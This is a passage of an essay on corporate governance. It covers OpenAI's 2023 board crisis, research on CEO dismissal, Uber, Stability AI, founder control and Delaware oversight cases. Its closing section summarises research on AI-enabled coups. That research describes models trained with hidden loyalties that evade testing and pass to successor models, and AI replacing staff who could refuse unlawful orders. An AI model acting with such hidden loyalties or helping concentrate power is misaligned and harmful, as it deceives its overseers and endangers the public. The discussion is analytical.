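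The letter is a weaker measure. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit them to leaving, and once most of the company had signed, a missing name would have stood out. According to a person with direct knowledge of the talks, quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), the directors were prepared to test whether employees would quit. They settled before finding out, and Altman later said OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

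Altman also knew about the letter before the board received it. He and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he asked whether it was time to send the letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". His question shows that he had a say in the letter's timing, which made it a bargaining tool for him as well as a protest by his staff, but it does not show that he organised it.

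Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because it gave the seven hundred employees somewhere to go. Microsoft had publicly hired their leaders and was ready to take everyone. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion, or more than $30 million per employee, to match their pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned. He said he would have preferred not to hire Altman's team, but the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

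Employees had a more immediate financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal had put the purchase in doubt. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to The Information. The sale was going ahead again as soon as Altman returned, and *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that it could reach $1 billion, possibly more. If current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though former employees and other investors could sell too.

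Money and loyalty would both lead an employee to sign, so the motive can't be inferred from the number of signatures. Comparing the earliest signatories with the largest shareholders might help distinguish the two. Money probably explains the near-unanimity better than it explains the first resignations, because few workforces reach 97% agreement out of personal loyalty alone.

### What Microsoft could and could not do

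The published messages contain no threat from Microsoft to withhold its computers. OpenAI could not train or run its models without them, so such a threat might have ended the dispute within hours. Nadella's statements of 17 and 19 November both said that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership, and in the second he looked forward to working with Shear. GeekWire notes that the exhibits are only a partial selection, but Musk's lawyers chose them, and because Musk was also suing Microsoft, they had good reason to include a threat if they had found one. The directors knew without being told how much they depended on Microsoft.

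Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it did have contractual rights. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019 gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. These needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. If the same terms still applied in 2023, the directors could dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft but needed its consent to merge with Anthropic.

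Microsoft's influence on the settlement is much better documented. On 21 November Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible directors. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged at trial objecting to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He and his colleagues discussed 14 names, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board.

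Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Summers's appointment partly supports Nadella's account, because Smith had called Summers "too risky". Still, a dismissed chief executive was helping to choose the people who would supervise him and investigate his dismissal, and was seeking his largest investor's approval of them. The directors must have been in a weak bargaining position to accept a board chosen this way.

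### No successor and no explanation

The board might have withstood the pressure if it had found someone to run the company. It named Murati without securing her support and replaced her with Shear after two days. In their letter, staff specifically objected to the replacement, calling it "against the best interests of the company". Employees knew so little about Shear that Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". The merger talks with Anthropic are further evidence that the directors had no settled plan for OpenAI's leadership when they voted to remove Altman.

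This failure made every other problem worse. A successor the researchers trusted could have given them a reason to stay and given Nadella someone to deal with. Nadella had at first tried to work with the board's choice, promising support "to Mira and the team" in his statement on Friday.

The directors also explained very little. Their Sunday statement restated the complaint about candour as "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" and again gave no examples. Nadella told the jury that he could get no clear answers from directors, and that there may have been some "jealousies". Without an explanation, people at Microsoft supplied their own. Scott told colleagues in an email on Sunday that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Readers of that email would have taken the dispute for a personal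 quarrel, although the directors considered it a failure of oversight.

OpenAI's executives were just as dissatisfied. At one meeting, they told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

A fuller account of the directors' reasons might not have saved the dismissal. Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and she knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but she still worked for his return. The directors had not tested the evidence that came from her, and they could hardly publish it without exposing her. Details would probably have divided the staff more evenly, but they might also have started a public argument that the directors were badly prepared to win.

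Legal advice may have contributed to the board's silence, though this explanation for its defeat has the least evidence. Sutskever testified that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Lawyers commonly tell directors to say little about a dismissal because a specific accusation can lead to a lawsuit, and both Altman and OpenAI's investors were considering litigation that weekend. But Sutskever's remark, as reported, does not identify the advice, which could have concerned the timing or procedure instead.

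### Rightly dismissed, or rightly restored?

On one reading, the board did its job but was overpowered by people who had shares to sell or an investment to protect. OpenAI's founders had designed the board for such a moment. Fortune (2023) reported that employees and investors in the commercial company had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first". The directors acted within their powers after concluding that they could not trust what their chief executive told them.

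When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that she had said something to that effect. A charity that exists to make AI safe could prefer closure to a dangerous course, but in November 2023 most of the staff would probably have carried on the same work at Microsoft, under Altman, with no non-profit board above them. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

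Anyone who holds this view must also explain why, if the directors were sure of their case, some of them were discussing Altman's return by the next morning. Altman asked Murati in a text why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The directors had time to prepare a successor and an explanation, and they still had three of the four votes when they settled. Altman said in Davos that the board "did have all of the power", but this was true only of its formal control.

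On the opposite reading, the directors acted rashly, and the staff and investors corrected them. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". Even Sutskever thought the process was rushed, and WilmerHale confirmed that the board never gave Altman a hearing. On this view, a board that risks the whole organisation on untested evidence deserves to lose, even if its charter allows the decision.

This account is persuasive about the procedure but much less so about the result. The directors' critics complained that nobody had told them the reasons for the dismissal, so they could not have known those reasons were bad. They demanded Altman's return before anyone had investigated him. The two people who supplied the memo and most of its evidence changed sides without withdrawing their criticisms, and both repeated them under oath. The hasty dismissal was a good reason to hold a proper inquiry, perhaps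 with Altman on leave, but it did not by itself justify reinstating him first. Altman's supporters can answer that the company might not have survived until an inquiry was finished, since WilmerHale's review took about three months and the staff were threatening to leave at once.

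## Why do boards put up with a domineering chief executive while the company grows?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman while the company was growing fast, and within three days most of its staff had threatened to leave. Directors who fear that outcome may put up with conduct they would not accept at a struggling company. Timidity explains some of this, but directors also have trouble telling how much of the growth is due to the chief executive.

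### Crediting the chief executive with the market

Economists usually advise boards to judge a chief executive by how the company performs relative to its industry. Suppose a company's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in its industry. If the industry gains 25% in a year, the company should gain 30% whoever runs it. If it gains only 20%, it has done poorly, but the shareholders have little reason to complain because their shares are worth a fifth more.

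Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested whether boards discount industry conditions when deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. In a sample of 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009, they found 3,365 changes of chief executive and classified 875 of them as dismissals. They then split each company's performance into the part predicted by its peers' results and the part that was its own. If boards fully discounted industry conditions, only the company's own part would affect dismissals, but a fall in the industry part from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of dismissal. Industry conditions made little difference for chief executives who were beating their peers, but boards dismissed far fewer of those who were lagging in good times than in bad.

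Jenter and Kanaan suggest that a downturn may expose weaknesses in a chief executive that a boom hides, or may demand different skills. In either case, a board could reasonably wait while the company is growing.

The finding that industry returns affect dismissals is disputed. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, point out that companies rarely admit to dismissing anyone, so researchers use press reports and age to decide which departures were forced. Under one common method, a departure at 59 usually counts as forced and a departure at 60 as voluntary. Journalists may also be quicker to call a departure a dismissal when results are bad, which would create a false link between dismissals and performance. When Fee and colleagues varied methodological choices like these, the effect of industry returns mostly disappeared, while the effect of the company's own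 performance remained strong. They concluded that boards judge chief executives against their industry.

Later research suggests that boards read too much into small differences in performance. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that boards dismiss chief executives less often when returns are barely above zero than when they are barely below it, although so small a difference reveals almost nothing about ability. Between 1993 and 2018, boards became less prone to this error with absolute returns but more prone to it with returns relative to other companies. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) estimates that 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened had performance been good, a method that avoids having to classify each departure as forced or voluntary. It also finds that boards seem to learn slowly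 about a chief executive's ability.

Directors may not learn much about a chief executive from share prices anyway. Board Agenda (2021) reported that the researchers Bris and Zargari concluded that chief executives explain only around 2% of the variability in stock returns. Judging a chief executive is even harder for a frontier lab's directors, because they can compare the lab with only a handful of rivals, most of which are benefiting from the same boom.

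### Competing for founders

Investors often give up the power to remove a founder before they have any conduct to judge. Young technology companies raise money in rounds from venture capital firms, which take shares and usually seats on the board. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, tracked the boards of 7,780 US start-ups from 2002 to 2017. Investors held most board seats after the second round in 60% of companies that first raised money in 2003, compared with about 25% of those that first raised money in 2013.

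Ewens and Malenko attribute much of this change to bargaining power. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so start-ups in some industries no longer had to buy expensive hardware. Investor control became less common in those industries relative to others. Founders also kept control more often where venture firms had more unspent money. Frontier labs need billions of dollars for computers, so by this reasoning their investors should have more bargaining power. But a lab with several eager investors can still make them compete with one another.

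Venture firms have a particular reason to indulge founders. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, start from the fact that one or two companies usually produce most of a fund's gains. If a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and one returns fifty times the investment, the fund receives $250 million from that company. Preventing a disaster at any of the other 19 saves the fund at most $5 million. But if the most successful company's founder hears that the fund removes chief executives and goes elsewhere, the fund misses a profit of $245 million.

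Broughman and Wansley argue that investors also offer founders job security and other private benefits in return for bolder strategies. A founder has most of their wealth and career in one company and may prefer to be cautious, while investors can spread their risk over many companies. People outside the bargain, including customers and the public, bear some of the risk without compensation.

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates one risk of this arrangement, using 614 cases of alleged fraud at US venture-backed start-ups. Fraud was 88% more likely where founders controlled the board than where investors did or neither side had a majority. The pattern held in comparisons of the same company at different times. Later fraud was also 27% more common when valuations in a start-up's industry were one standard deviation higher at the time of its first venture round.

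The 614 cases are not all proven frauds, because they include lawsuits that courts dismissed. The risk is also small in absolute terms. Dyck and colleagues detected fraud at 1.85% of companies that had raised at least $10 million, and an investor hoping for a fifty-fold return might accept nearly double that risk. Founders had little to fear either, since those accused of fraud went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused.

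Control of the board also affects who is there to object. The average board in Ewens and Malenko's sample had 4.5 members, including 1.7 executives and only 0.8 independent directors. An executive who votes against the chief executive is voting against their own boss. Even an outside director may hesitate to oppose the founder who offered them the seat.

Even when most directors have doubts about the chief executive, they may hesitate to act because after a dismissal the company can lose its staff, its next funding round and its public reputation within days, as nearly happened at OpenAI. The harm from keeping the chief executive comes later, perhaps after the directors have left, and may never come at all. At Uber and Stability AI, investors put off a confrontation until publicity had made waiting harmful too.

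### Uber

Travis Kalanick became chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in December 2010, and the venture firm Benchmark invested two months later. By 2017 Benchmark held about 20% of the votes and Kalanick about 16%, so he could not win a shareholder vote on his own votes alone.

In May 2016 an Uber officer asked the directors and main investors to expand the board from eight voting seats to eleven and let Kalanick fill the three new ones. Benchmark agreed. When it later sued him, it said in its *Verified Complaint* (2017) that it believed the change would have failed without its votes.

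The board knew by then that Uber was buying Otto, a self-driving start-up founded by the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski, for an estimated $680 million. Uber had also hired investigators to check whether Otto's staff had kept Google's files. Benchmark said nobody told it about the investigators' interim findings of April 2016, and alleged that Kalanick alone decided to withhold them from the board. It made the allegation against Kalanick "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

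The situation changed in early 2017. Waymo, Google's former self-driving division, sued Uber in February, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before he left. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, investigated allegations of sexual harassment and discrimination. His report began with a recommendation to "review and reallocate" Kalanick's responsibilities, according to eWeek's *VC Firm Benchmark Capital Sues to Oust Kalanick From Uber’s Board*.

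Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner who had served on Uber's board, then persuaded four other major shareholders to endorse a letter asking Kalanick to resign, as Fortune (2017) reported. They cited the Waymo lawsuit and Greyball, a technology Uber had used to deceive officials trying to catch lawbreaking drivers. Kalanick resigned on 20 June. Benchmark says it refrained from suing him or joining a public campaign to remove him because he promised to let other directors approve two of his three board appointments. He immediately took the third seat himself and, according to Benchmark, refused to sign an agreement that would have made the promise binding.

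Benchmark sued in August. Kalanick called the lawsuit "riddled with lies", according to Fox Business' *Early Uber investor sues former CEO Travis Kalanick*. In court papers, he also accused the firm of carrying out its plan against him "at the most shameful" of times, immediately after his mother's death (Fortune, 2017).

Benchmark's conduct looks lax even on its own account. It gave Kalanick the right to fill more than a quarter of Uber's board, and its defence is that nothing he had told it gave cause for doubt. At the time, he had been praising his own management and Uber's achievements to Gurley. An investor that relies on a chief executive to report his own failings has little protection if he withholds them.

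### Stability AI

In August 2022 the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had helped to create. About ten days later the investment firm Coatue wrote to Stability's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque. Within another ten days he told a confidant he had an offer. The deal closed in September, with Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and others investing $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million.

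*Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reconstructs events at Stability AI from documents and interviews with 20 people, many of them unnamed. The investors had over a month to vet the company. They spoke to customers, reviewed its revenue and computing contract, and ran a background check on its founder, Mostaque. Yet by the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on the board, was telling the company to hire a new chief executive, according to a person familiar with the matter.

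Coatue did not make its doubts public. One person said the firm was still promoting the company and helping it recruit until a few days before *Forbes* published a critical article in June. Investors had asked Mostaque to raise more money, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, although he disputes that there were formal price discussions. An open quarrel over his leadership would have made new investors harder to find.

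*Forbes* alleged that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials, the company's partnerships and its abilities. He vehemently denied all of this. Stability's cash was running down as its computing bills rose. Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by the cash position and that recent figures did not match earlier discussions, according to documents that Mathews and Garfinkle reviewed. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October, reportedly because Intel's new investment in Stability created a conflict. On 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's leaders to demand that Mostaque resign and that they explore a sale. It also asked for details of payments to him, his wife and two other executives. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments.

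Coatue could not enforce its demand. Mostaque said he held a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism to remove him. The remaining directors were Mostaque, two of his executives and an early investor, Jim O'Shaughnessy.

Fortune (2024) reported that he stayed for another five months while senior staff continued to leave. When he resigned in March 2024, he said it was time to make sure that AI "remains open and decentralised", according to VentureBeat. O'Shaughnessy, the chairman, thanked him for his "relentless commitment", UKTN reported in *Stability AI CEO resigns amid senior staff exodus* (2024). Mathews and Garfinkle describe a long campaign by investors to remove him, but neither he nor O'Shaughnessy described his departure as a dismissal in these public statements.

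If the account of January 2023 is right, Coatue's director had doubts nine months before the firm demanded a resignation. He could at least have raised them at board meetings then, but by October Coatue had given up its seat. Benchmark still had enough votes and allies at Uber to make a request for resignation hard to ignore, while the founder of the company Coatue had invested in could refuse.

### The case for "founder mode"

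Some business writers think boards should tolerate forceful leaders, especially when technology is changing fast. In *Why the AI age calls for ‘founder mode’*, Shontell (2026) describes a hands-on style in which a leader rejects inherited assumptions, stays close to the work and acts quickly. Both founders and hired managers can adopt it. She calls Kalanick "perhaps the most hardcore embodiment" of it. On this view, a board that insists on consensus will get late and unoriginal decisions.

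Research by Zheng, of Oxford's business school, gives this argument some support. He found that boards dismiss powerful chief executives less often in uncertain times, and that these executives perform better without receiving higher pay. He infers that boards keep them because they are effective, and suggests that they act faster and share information with directors more willingly. The finding therefore does less to excuse a chief executive accused of withholding information from the board, even one who may act fast.

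The older evidence is more about how widely companies' results vary than about their average. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira reasoned that a group's decision is a compromise between its members' judgments, so their errors partly cancel out. In the simplest case, the average of four independent judgments has half the standard deviation of a single one. A company that follows one person's judgment should therefore have more extreme results, both good and bad.

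A study of 336 large US companies from 1992 to 1999 counted a chief executive as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on the board, or held the top titles alone. After allowing for the market, the standard deviation of average monthly returns was 1.4% among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives and 0.7% among the fifth with the least powerful. Being a founder had the clearest effect, increasing the typical monthly deviation from the expected return by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average deviation of 6.5 points.

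Founders also did better on average. Their companies' return on assets was about 1.7 percentage points higher, other things being equal, and their market values were higher relative to their assets. But Adams and colleagues chose their companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and looked back to 1992. A founder who had ruined a company by 1998 would not be in the sample. Leaving out such founders makes the average founder look better and probably makes the spread in results look smaller than it was.

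### Do the returns show that founder control works?

The most striking figures in favour of founders come from dual-class companies, which usually have supervoting shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 15 of them among the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025. Large investors have opposed dual-class shares for years, but the technology companies they most want to own are especially likely to use them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

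Ritter also measures returns over the three years after listing, leaving out the first day's price jump. He compares them with returns for the whole market and for companies of similar size and valuation.

| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average return compared with the market | Average return compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +13.8% | +18.6% |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −15.4% | −2.4% |
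| Other, dual-class | 615 | −17.1% | −12.1% |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | −25.8% | −13.8% |

Measured against similar companies, dual-class technology listings outperformed single-class ones by 21 percentage points, while outside technology the gap was under two points. An advocate of founder mode could argue that this fits the theory, because personal control should help most where technology changes fastest.

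But Ritter's dual-class and single-class technology companies also differ in when they listed, so the comparison is partly between two periods in the history of technology shares. By his yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class companies listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies listed in 1999 and 2000, just before the dot-com crash. A few enormous successes could also lift an average across 309 companies. And we can't tell from the share structure whether a founder was still in charge, let alone domineering.

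Few founders gain lasting control of a listed company. Broughman and Fried studied 18,000 start-ups in *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (2020) and found that 60% of founders were no longer chief executive when their company listed. Only half of the rest kept the job for another three years. At the first round of venture funding, a founder had a 0.4% chance of eventually having real control of a listed company for three years. Those who manage it have usually built something investors badly want to own, so their control may be a result of their success rather than its cause.

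This kind of selection cannot easily explain the whole gap in Ritter's figures. He measures returns from the first day's closing price, which already reflects whatever promise buyers could see. Either the founders with extra votes were better than the market realised, or their control helped, or technology shares did unexpectedly well in the years when most of their companies listed. His averages cannot separate these possibilities.

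Among younger companies, those whose founders keep more control tend to be worth less. Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups between 2005 and 2012. For each additional position of power a founder held, such as being chairman as well as chief executive, the company was worth 17.1% to 22% less, according to strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*. Selection may be at work here too, in the opposite direction. If a start-up isn't worth much and attracts little outside money, no investors demand board seats and its founder keeps control.

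Studies of what happens when founders leave are more relevant to the choice a board faces. Broughman and Wansley cite a 2018 study by Ewens and Marx, which found causal evidence that venture investors improve companies' performance by replacing founders. That finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule of leaving founders alone. But the investors chose which founders to replace, so the companies whose founders they kept might not have benefited from the same change.

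## When does a chief executive's dominance become a governance failure?

Financial results alone can't distinguish a strong leader from a governance failure, because a company can earn excellent returns while its governance fails or lose money while its governance works. There are three other standards, and a chief executive can fail any one of them while passing the other two. The legal standard is whether someone broke a duty that a court would enforce. The functional standard is whether the board can still learn what it needs to know, reach its own decision and make management obey it. The third standard is whether so few people can stop the leader that the public is at risk.

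### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware's courts presume that directors acted carefully and in good faith (Chandler 2005, *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*). To overcome that presumption, a shareholder must show that the directors breached a duty. The directors must then prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. If the shareholder cannot show a breach, the decision stands unless it was waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would think the company had received enough in return.

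A foolish decision can pass this test. Chandler quotes an earlier judge, William Allen, who wrote that even a decision a court considers "stupid" or "egregious" does not make directors liable if they used a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. Allen reasoned that directors usually own a tiny part of the company, so they gain little if a bold project succeeds but could owe the entire loss if it fails.

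Suppose a director owns 0.1% of a company that can stake $1 billion on an even chance of gaining $3 billion. The expected gain is $1 billion, and the director's share is $1 million. If losing the bet carried a 1% risk of personal liability for the whole loss, the director's expected cost would be $5 million, so a cautious director would vote against the project even though it is good for the shareholders.

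Carelessness breaches the duty of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, which Delaware's courts define as something close to recklessness. Even then directors seldom pay, because most Delaware companies have a charter clause that protects directors from damages for carelessness alone. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages usually have to prove one of those.

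### The duty to keep watch

The business judgment rule protects directors who make a decision, including a deliberate decision to do nothing, but not directors who never considered the matter. Allen addressed such directors in the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. He described what lawyers now call the oversight duty, which the law firm Cadwalader divides into two parts: directors must set up a system that brings them information, and they must respond to "red flags" that suggest misconduct.

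Allen set a high threshold for liability. As Chandler quotes him, a shareholder must show a lack of good faith through a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Allen thought this high threshold probably benefited shareholders because it kept qualified people willing to serve as directors.

Few shareholders met that test before *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. In 2015 the Texas ice-cream maker Blue Bell recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for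 a company that made only ice cream, and that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor such a risk themselves.

*Marchand* made it legally risky for directors to stay uninformed, and four years later a case about McDonald's created some risk for officers who keep them uninformed. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Workers had twice filed coordinated complaints with the federal employment regulator, and walkouts followed in 30 cities the first time and 10 the second.

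Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, held that officers owe an oversight duty within their areas of responsibility. They must make a good-faith effort to gather information and either deal with a red flag or report it upward. Laster's definition of a red flag includes information that the board "would wish to have". An officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking can't ignore it because it concerns another department. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company and so should have the widest duty. But an officer is liable only for acting in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a red flag.

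The McDonald's case ended without a finding that anyone had breached this duty. Laster dismissed the claims against the directors on 1 March 2023, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) reported. The Delaware Court of Chancery later dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, because it belonged to the company and the shareholders had neither asked the board to pursue it nor shown that asking would be futile. To bring such a claim against a chief executive, shareholders must likewise either ask the board to sue or persuade a judge that the directors are too compromised to decide, and a board that the chief executive dominates is unlikely to sue.

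### One-man rule at Disney

In 1995 Michael Eisner, who had run Disney successfully for eleven years, wanted to hire Michael Ovitz as its president. Ovitz was one of Hollywood's most powerful agents and had been Eisner's friend for nearly 25 years. Eisner told only a small circle of directors about the talks. On 14 August Ovitz signed a letter agreement with the company, and Eisner issued a press release the same day. The appointment still legally required the board's approval, but everyone involved already regarded it as done. The board approved it six weeks later. Ovitz lasted fourteen months and left with severance benefits worth as much as $140 million, according to the law firm Dorsey (2005).

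Shareholders sued, and after a 37-day trial Chandler wrote that Eisner had "enthroned himself as the omnipotent and infallible monarch of his personal Magic Kingdom". Eisner had filled the board with friends and acquaintances. One director was his personal lawyer, who also negotiated Ovitz's contract on Disney's behalf. Another was an administrator at a school that three of Eisner's children had attended.

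Chandler nevertheless found that Eisner had breached no duty. He held that a chief executive generally does not have to keep the board continuously informed or get its permission in advance. Nothing in the statute, Disney's charter, its bylaws or any board resolution prevented Eisner from acting as he did. Eisner knew Ovitz's career well, so he was not grossly negligent about the facts. He also sincerely believed that acting quickly would help the company, which was enough for good faith.

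Similar reasoning protected the directors when Eisner dismissed Ovitz without a board vote. The bylaws gave Eisner authority over the other officers, so the directors had no duty to vote. But Chandler added that a chief executive may not act against the board's express wishes. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in June 2006 and called the directors' choices "protected business judgments", as Morris James (2006) reported.

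This limit gives submissive directors very little help. A chief executive can't disobey a board that gives no orders, so the more passive the directors are, the harder it is to show that he exceeded his authority. Chandler suggested in a footnote that the requirement of good faith might protect shareholders from "an imperial CEO" with a "supine or passive board", where the usual duties of care and loyalty were too weak. The idea didn't change the result, because Eisner had acted in good faith.

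### Control without a majority at Tesla

Shareholders have a better chance against a dominant chief executive who stands to gain personally. In January 2018 Tesla's board approved a pay plan for Elon Musk worth up to $55.8 billion. He would earn stock options in twelve blocks, each covering 1% of the company's shares, as Tesla reached targets for its market value and for either revenue or profit. McCormick (2024) found in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* that the plan was 250 times larger than the median plan at comparable companies.

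Courts normally defer to a board's business judgment on a chief executive's pay, but not when the chief executive is a controlling stockholder. Musk held only 21.9% of Tesla's votes, but McCormick, the trial judge, concluded that he controlled the company "at least as to this transaction".

Her evidence came mostly from Musk's relationships with the negotiators and from how they behaved. The chair of the pay committee had known Musk for 15 years, and another member regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been his divorce lawyer. Musk changed the timetable or the terms just before six of the ten meetings at which the board and committee discussed the plan. Nobody bargained hard with him, and the committee's chair testified that "we were not on different sides of things."

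This finding of control meant the directors had to prove that the plan was fair, and they failed. They argued that shareholders were giving up about 6% of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. McCormick cancelled the plan. She answered that Musk's existing shares earned him more than $10 billion for every $50 billion rise in Tesla's value, and that the board had never asked whether it needed the plan to keep him.

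On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated Musk's pay plan and awarded nominal damages to the shareholder who had sued (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2025). Musk had met every target by January 2023. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), the court objected that taking back his options would be inequitable, that it could not return everyone to their original position, and that his existing shares were no substitute for pay. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother had also backed the plan twice, giving it 73% of their votes in 2018 and approving it again after Tesla sent them McCormick's opinion.

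The justices did not decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla. They had "varying views on the liability determination", in a passage quoted by Morris James, and agreed only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. McCormick's finding that he had controlled it therefore stands without their endorsement. It is also a doubtful guide to future cases, because Musk's 21.9% stake would fall short of the one-third threshold now in Delaware's statute.

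McCormick could examine the plan's fairness only because Musk had a personal interest that other shareholders did not share. A chief executive who forces through a product launch or a research programme usually has no such conflict, so a judge would be more likely to follow the Disney ruling and defer to the board.

### A board that no longer works

A board fails the functional standard once it can no longer learn what it needs to know, decide for itself or have its decisions obeyed, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Tesla's directors met often and had plenty of documents, but they hardly formed a view of their own on Musk's pay. OpenAI's directors reached their own decision in 2023 but could not make it last. Disney's full board learned of Ovitz's appointment too late to refuse him without embarrassment.

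A chief executive's dominance may be a governance failure even while the company is doing well and has harmed nobody. One reason is that a clean record reveals little about whether the board works. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of making a disastrous mistake that a working board would stop. Even if its board can stop nothing, the company has a 77% chance of getting through five years without one. Blue Bell had made ice cream for more than a century when its products killed people.

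Directors also need reliable ways to hear from staff before a crisis starts. A board that has never spoken privately to the head of safety will struggle to get candid answers on the day a model causes serious harm. Investors, employees and regulators rely on the board too. If a lab tells them that its directors oversee safety when the directors can't, it is misleading them, even if its models turn out to be harmless.

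The standard does not condemn ordinary delegation, which Aghion and Tirole's model suggests may be sensible, because a board that delegates a decision can still take it back. A board that lets its chief executive decide on product launches still has control if it can end the arrangement next month and management will comply. But outsiders can't easily verify that management would comply, because even the board doesn't find out until it gives an unwelcome order.

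Directors who apply the standard to themselves are also judging their own case. A director who keeps losing arguments with the chief executive may sincerely mistake disagreement for being cut off. OpenAI's directors are a cautionary example because they relied partly on untested evidence.

Chandler's broader objection in the opinion is that shareholders and markets, not judges, should correct bad decisions that directors make in good faith, because directors who fear punishment for the outcome will avoid risk. This argument is persuasive when the losses fall on shareholders, who chose the investment and can usually sell, but it is much weaker when they fall on people who never invested.

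The objections count more against dismissing the chief executive than against repairing the board. If directors wrongly suspect that management has cut them off, asking senior staff to brief them directly takes a few hours and causes some irritation, but dismissing the chief executive on the same suspicion could destroy the company. The board's loss of function is therefore reason enough to rebuild its access and authority before any harm occurs, but it does not by itself prove that the chief executive did anything wrong.

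### Leaders who no longer need their staff

A board that functions well can still approve something that endangers the public, and the legal duties discussed so far mainly protect the company and its shareholders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that there is a much larger danger, that very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. The paper's concern extends to heads of government and military commanders as well as the leaders of AI companies.

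Their argument begins with the help that any would-be dictator needs. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to administer them, and engineers have to keep essential systems running. Each of these people can refuse, resign or warn others, and the prospect of refusal deters some attempts. If AI systems can do the same work, a leader can replace the people who might refuse with systems that obey. This check on power then disappears without anyone changing a law, unless the developers have built the systems to refuse unlawful orders.

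Hidden loyalties are one of the main concerns. Someone with enough influence over a model's training might make the model secretly favour one person while appearing to serve everybody. Governments and companies could then test the model, find nothing wrong and use it in important roles. If the model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

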